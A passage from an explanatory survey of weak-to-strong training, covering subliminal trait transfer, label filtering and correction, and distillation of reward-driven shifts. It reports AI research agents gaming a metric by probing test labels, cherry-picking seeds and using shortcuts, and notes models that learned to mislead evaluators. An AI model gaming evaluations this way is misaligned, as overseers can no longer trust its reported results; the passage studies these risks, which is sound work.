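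It remains unclear whether regularization can also prevent subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping the student's predictions close to the original model's, especially early in training, reduced unwanted transfer and preserved most of what the student was meant to learn. Feng and colleagues found that a stronger pull towards the original model increased transfer, but they tested this on selected preference data rather than numbers. They also chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, so their results don't show how strong the effect usually is.

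### When the teacher is a less capable version of the student

A weak teacher often comes from the same base model as its student. It might be a checkpoint saved before pretraining finished. Tang and colleagues tested how much the relationship between the two models matters. They fine-tuned Pythia teachers to prefer certain animals, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. Control students learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the preferred animal a higher probability than every control, and the median gain among those students.

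| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |

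Transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but sharing one makes it much stronger in Pythia models. Among OLMo models, using the same model as teacher and student also helped, but sharing only the initial weights gave no clear advantage. Some of the Pythia students trained for so long that their general language ability declined, so the gains may be larger than they would be in normal use.

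Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. When students learned from numbers, transfer was weak if both checkpoints were early, and later teachers generally passed on more to the same student. There were exceptions, such as a Pythia teacher saved after 85,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which influenced students from later checkpoints more than one from its own checkpoint.

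With soft labels, much weaker teachers were enough. The student wrote ordinary text and trained to match the teacher's next-word probabilities. In all 33 sets of comparisons, a teacher with only 2,000 steps of pretraining passed its preference for bears to students with at least 8,000 steps. The later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to the 2,000-step student. Similarly, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed on the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but learned little from any of them.

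Soft labels are a more open channel than numbers, however, because they include the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, transfer between identical models fell sharply but didn't disappear. Transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared. So between models of different sizes, most of the influence seems to come from probabilities that refer directly to the trait.

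These experiments show that low capability doesn't make a teacher harmless. If the student starts from the same model as the teacher, a developer can't rule out unwanted traits by checking that the teacher's labels are accurate or by filtering its text for explicit references to those traits. However, the experiments mostly concern animal preferences in small models, and they don't show that an early checkpoint would pass on dishonesty or a willingness to cause harm.

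A dataset that seems safe when tested on one student may still affect another that trains on it differently. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they found named the teacher's favourite animal. For some other models, their method recovered the trait from data that had no visible effect on the student. Training the student differently, such as by adjusting only its word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), could then bring the trait out.

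## How can training keep what a weak teacher gets right?

Earlier sections covered ways to limit a weak teacher's overall influence, such as lowering α, dropping the teacher once the student overtakes it, or adding the confidence loss. More selective methods discard labels that are probably wrong, correct labels before training, or transfer what the teacher has learned without copying its answers.

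### Selecting which labels to trust

The simplest filter keeps the labels on which the teacher is most confident, but a weak teacher can be confidently wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use a trust function, a small neural network that estimates from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct. It works in four steps:

1. The teacher answers questions from a related dataset that has true answers.
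2. The small network learns to predict whether each answer is right from the teacher's last-layer activations at the answer's final token.
3. The teacher labels the new data, and the small network scores each label.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and then scored labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. About 98% of the labels it kept from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher were correct.

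The table shows recovery, which is 0% for the untouched student and 100% for a student trained on true labels. Each comparison used the same number of training examples.

| Task | Teacher → student | Random weak labels | Teacher's most confident labels | Trust function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 7B | 48% | 47% | 99% |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 12% | 18% | 96% |
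| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 87% | 83% | 101% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 84% | 79% | 91% |
| MATH problems | Gemma3-1B → Llama3.1-8B | −47% | −74% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 95% | 94% | 110% |

Across all the students, trust functions recovered 93% to 114% on general knowledge and 89% to 92% on competition mathematics. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because random weak labels also did well and nearly a third of the answers the trust function kept were wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models often improve in mathematics even when many of the answers they train on are wrong. The Llama result is better evidence, since both random and confident labels made that student worse.

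The 100% mark is also lower than it sounds. In the general knowledge tests, it is the performance of a student trained on at most 2,000 true labels, and a student trained on more might do better. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery starting from zero accuracy, because untrained students rarely produced valid moves. The chess trust function also learned from labelled puzzles of the same kind, which a developer could have used to train the student directly.

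Students trained on filtered labels sometimes beat those trained on true ones, perhaps because trust functions favour easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this explanation by training students on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as those the trust function chose. The random puzzles raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function. But they lowered a 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%, while the trust function raised it to 44.1%. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the larger student's gain.

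Replacing the kept labels with the official answers changed about 5% of them. The largest student then scored 43.6%, still well above the 39.9% it reached with true labels on randomly chosen puzzles, so most of the benefit came from which puzzles the trust function selected. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also good, and a chess engine often rated them above the official answer.

Good selection also made it possible to chain models, as in bootstrapping, so that each trained student taught the next. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% this way, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher.

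Trust functions don't transfer well to a different kind of task. The one trained on MMLU scored a correct label higher than a wrong one 92% of the time on other multiple-choice datasets. One trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on those datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A developer therefore needs true answers to questions in a similar format to train one.

Developers must also decide how many labels to keep, and in the general knowledge tests Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true labels to set this number. They also offer a method that needs only a small labelled sample. If n of the sample's labels score above some threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

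r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose 500 labels score above the threshold and 3% of them are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most about 8.5%. In the paper's test, limiting the error rate to 10% left 16% of the labels. The guarantee covers a threshold chosen in advance, so trying many thresholds and keeping the best one weakens it.

Even a perfect filter can't provide a correct answer that the teacher never gives. If a teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, the filter removes all of those reviews from the training data. The student then learns nothing false about sarcasm, but has to rely on what it already knows.

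### Correcting labels with the student's own opinion

Training can replace a doubtful label with a better estimate instead of discarding it. Some of the most successful methods of this kind came from the automated study by Wen and colleagues, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as researchers. Each started with a different broad suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with the human researchers' 0.23, in five days and at a cost of about $18,000.

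One of their methods, which reached 0.78, shows how correction can work without true labels:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Its average preference is the starting estimate.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each example. The clues are the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree. The method chooses the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels.
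3. Combine the estimate and the label with Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that each reply is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities.
5. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the student initially gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The corrected probability for A is

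(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The label therefore lowers the student's probability for A, but A remains the more likely answer. If the teacher were more reliable on such examples, choosing B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the probability for A would fall to 31%. The confidence loss also combines the student's prediction with the teacher's label, but it gives the teacher the same weight on every example.

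The agents also found other useful signals. One method rewarded the student for confident answers that didn't depend on which reply came first, and reached 0.93. Another kept the labels that were consistent with which examples the student treated as similar, and reached 0.75. A much simpler method trained first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68.

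These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were tuning their methods on the test data. Besides running code to get the answers on the coding task, they found several other shortcuts:

- On mathematics, the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- On coding, they grouped solutions by the model that seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
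- They tried many random seeds and kept the best.
- They changed one prediction at a time and used the change in PGR to work out the true label.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such hacks. The tests on other tasks are more informative than the original scores. The agents' best method, with only its settings retuned, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

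The production trial mentioned earlier applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4 on a helpfulness dataset and gained half a point, which is within noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. But it had to choose A or B immediately, and letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.

Correction therefore depends on the student already tending towards the right answer. Errors that teacher and student share are a particular risk, because the method can treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. RAVEN has a similar weakness when several teachers make the same systematic errors.

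### Transferring what the teacher learned

When a small language model has improved through reinforcement learning, its predictions combine the improvement with everything it believed beforehand. Copying the final model transfers both. Several methods from 2026 instead compare the model with an earlier version of itself and transfer only the change. For each possible next token, the change is

shift = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

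Feng and colleagues use this shift in direct on-policy distillation (Direct-OPD). The student writes its own solutions, and training rewards tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of shift as a reward and reports consistent improvements over ordinary distillation in mathematics, science and coding.

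There is a mathematical reason to treat the shift as a reward. Reinforcement learning often maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength c, for drifting from the original model. At the best solution, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/c). Taking logarithms gives

log(after) − log(before) = reward/c − constant

where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. If training has reached that solution, the two versions of the small model together reveal the reward that separates them, and a larger model can learn from it.

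Suppose the student is partway through a problem and has three possible next tokens: one starts the right step, one starts a slower method that also works, and one is a mistake. Each token's new target probability is the student's probability multiplied by the ratio of the small model's "after" probability to its "before" probability, then rescaled so that the three add up to 100%.

| Next token | Student | Small model before | Small model after | Ratio | New target |
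|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 60% | 10% | 30% | 3 | 83% |
| Slower method | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 14% |
| Mistake | 10% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 3% |

After training, the small model still gives the mistake a higher probability than the right step, so copying it would cut the student's probability for the right step from 60% to 30%. But the small model has improved, and applying its improvement to the student raises that probability to 83%. Squaring the ratios would double the strength of the shift and raise the probability to 94%.

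Feng and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, to raise Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. They also raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 48.3% to 58.3%. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The method therefore saves the most compute when someone has already trained the small model.

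The shift is less reliable on text that neither version of the small model would write. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.01%, the ratio is 10, which is larger than the ratio for the right step in the example, but the change may mean nothing. Feng and colleagues suspect that this unreliability is why longer training attempts didn't help. Attempts of up to 6,000 tokens moved one student further in the small model's direction than attempts of up to 2,000, but its accuracy was lower (45.6% against 48.8%). The best penalty strength also varied between pairs of models.

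### Other differences between weak models

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) construct the new target explicitly, as in the table, and train the student to match it on text the student writes. Their method can use any pair of models in which one is better than the other. They tried three pairs with Qwen3-8B as the student and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

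| Better model | Worse model | Better model's score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 4B before it | 48.8% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 14.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| 4B with a correct hint | 4B with a wrong hint | 14.9% (no hint) | 17.0% | 18.4% |

In the first row, ordinary distillation from the better model reached 46.5%. But this teacher was weaker only in size. The student, Qwen3-8B, started far behind it with thinking mode off, so some of the large gain may be ability the student already had. The second row is a stricter test because the student started ahead of both small models and needed no new labels. The student's gain there was smaller, and on coding it was only 1.2 points.

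Subtracting the earlier model can also reduce side effects. After mathematics training, ordinary distillation slightly lowered the student's instruction-following score, from 26.3% to 25.9%, while the new method raised it to 27.0%. These differences are small, but *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) describes a plausible cause, which is that the preferences teachers inherit from their starting models can influence the student more than the changes made by their later training. In that study, removing the inherited part improved mathematics scores by 4.1 points when three teachers supervised one student, but gave no advantage with two.

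The same change between two checkpoints can also come from different paths. A shift of +1 might come from two steps of +0.5, or from a rise of 2 followed by a fall of 1. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) adds a checkpoint from the middle of training and weights each shift according to how much the early and late changes agree. It had the highest average among the distillation methods compared in all six combinations of student and subject. According to *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it remains unclear which shifts are useful and which students can benefit from them.

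### Letting a checker decide

A student that follows the shift alone can learn only from improvements the small model made. Park and colleagues avoid this limit in On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), which uses the shift only to adjust the student's own reinforcement learning. A program checks the student's answers, and the results determine how the student is updated. OPRD then takes the part of each update that points along the shift or directly against it, makes that part 50% larger, and leaves the rest unchanged.

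In the three-token example, suppose the student chooses the right step and its answer passes the check. Ordinary training would raise that token's score by 0.40, and OPRD raises it by 0.57. If the student instead succeeds with the slower method, which the shift doesn't favour, OPRD still increases the push towards that method, from 0.70 to 0.76, because the checker approved the answer. This lets the student depart from its teacher. As a side effect, OPRD then raises the mistake's score by 0.06, whereas ordinary training would have lowered it by 0.10, because moving away from the small model's changes partly undoes what that model learned about avoiding the mistake.

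With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.9% on mathematics, compared with 39.4% for both ordinary distillation and reinforcement learning with GRPO. These are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how quickly the student learned as well as its final score. The student also started at 26.0%, below its teacher's 38.7%. On logic puzzles, however, a teacher with only 29% accuracy helped its student reach about 88%.

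Park and colleagues compared several methods on one set of mathematics problems and two kinds of puzzles. OPRD averaged 60.8%, Yu and colleagues' method 49.2%, ordinary distillation 45.7% and Direct-OPD 37.8%. Direct-OPD's lower score doesn't show that it is generally worse than copying the teacher, because these students started far behind their teachers, which made copying less harmful than it was for the strong students in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Park and colleagues also used the published settings for the competing methods instead of tuning them for these tasks. OPRD had an important advantage because it could check the student's answers.

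OPRD can't help when every attempt at a problem fails, since there is no update to adjust. In one test with a small student and a larger teacher, most attempts were invalid and OPRD stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation reached 40.5%. The shift can also teach the student irrelevant habits. On one puzzle, the teacher's training had made its answers much shorter, so the student shortened its own and stalled at 52.5%. Measuring the shift from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening had happened, raised this to 89.5%.

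### Learning from a weaker version's mistakes

A weak model can also be useful as an example of what to avoid. Late in training on true labels, once a model is nearly certain of the right token, further training does little to make the wrong ones less likely. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by averaging the model's scores with those of an earlier version of itself and training on the combined prediction.

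Suppose the current model gives the right token 98% and two wrong ones 1% each, while the earlier version gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Averaging their scores gives about 88%, 8% and 4%. Only half of each combined score comes from the current model, so the push against each wrong token is half its combined probability: 0.04 for the first and 0.02 for the second, instead of 0.01 for each. Training therefore pushes harder against the wrong token that the earlier version considered more probable.

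This, combined with a scheme for choosing examples, raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics accuracy from 64.1% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's from 66.7% to 72.9%. Adding random noise during training raised the smaller model's accuracy only to 65.0%, so the benefit probably isn't just general regularization. On three of the benchmarks, choosing examples accounted for 2.2 points of a 5.8-point gain. Accuracy on some benchmarks fell after the third pass through the data.

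This method solves a different problem from the others, because it needs true labels for all of its training data. With weak labels, it would push the student harder towards the teacher's mistakes.

### What each method needs

Most of these methods use true answers somewhere, even if the student never sees them.

| Method | True answers needed | Other main assumption | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
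| Trust function | Labels for a related task in the same format | The teacher's activations reveal its errors | Examples the teacher never gets right |
| Bayesian label correction | None for training | The student already leans towards the right answer | Errors that teacher and student share |
| Direct-OPD | A reward for the small model's training | The small model's improvement also suits the student | Text that neither version of the small model would write |
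| Yu and colleagues' method | The same, or none when the pair differs only in size | The better model's advantage carries over | Flaws that the better model has and the worse one lacks |
| OPRD | A checker for the student's answers | The student sometimes succeeds | Problems where every attempt fails |
| Weak-driven learning | Labels for all the training data | The earlier version makes informative mistakes | Errors in the labels |

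A developer with a reliable checker will probably gain most from OPRD, which can correct a teacher's bad advice. If a checker was available only when training the small model, transferring the shift reuses the results of that training. Selecting or correcting labels is more realistic for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as judging chat replies.

Subtracting an earlier model from the trained one removes old habits but keeps everything that training added, including ways of exploiting the reward. The language models that learned to mislead human evaluators became more convincing without becoming more accurate. If a small model had learned this, the difference between it and its earlier version would favour convincing wrong answers, and a stronger student might use them to mislead people more effectively. The experiments on these methods mainly measured accuracy in subjects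 such as mathematics, coding and logic, so they would probably not have detected this.
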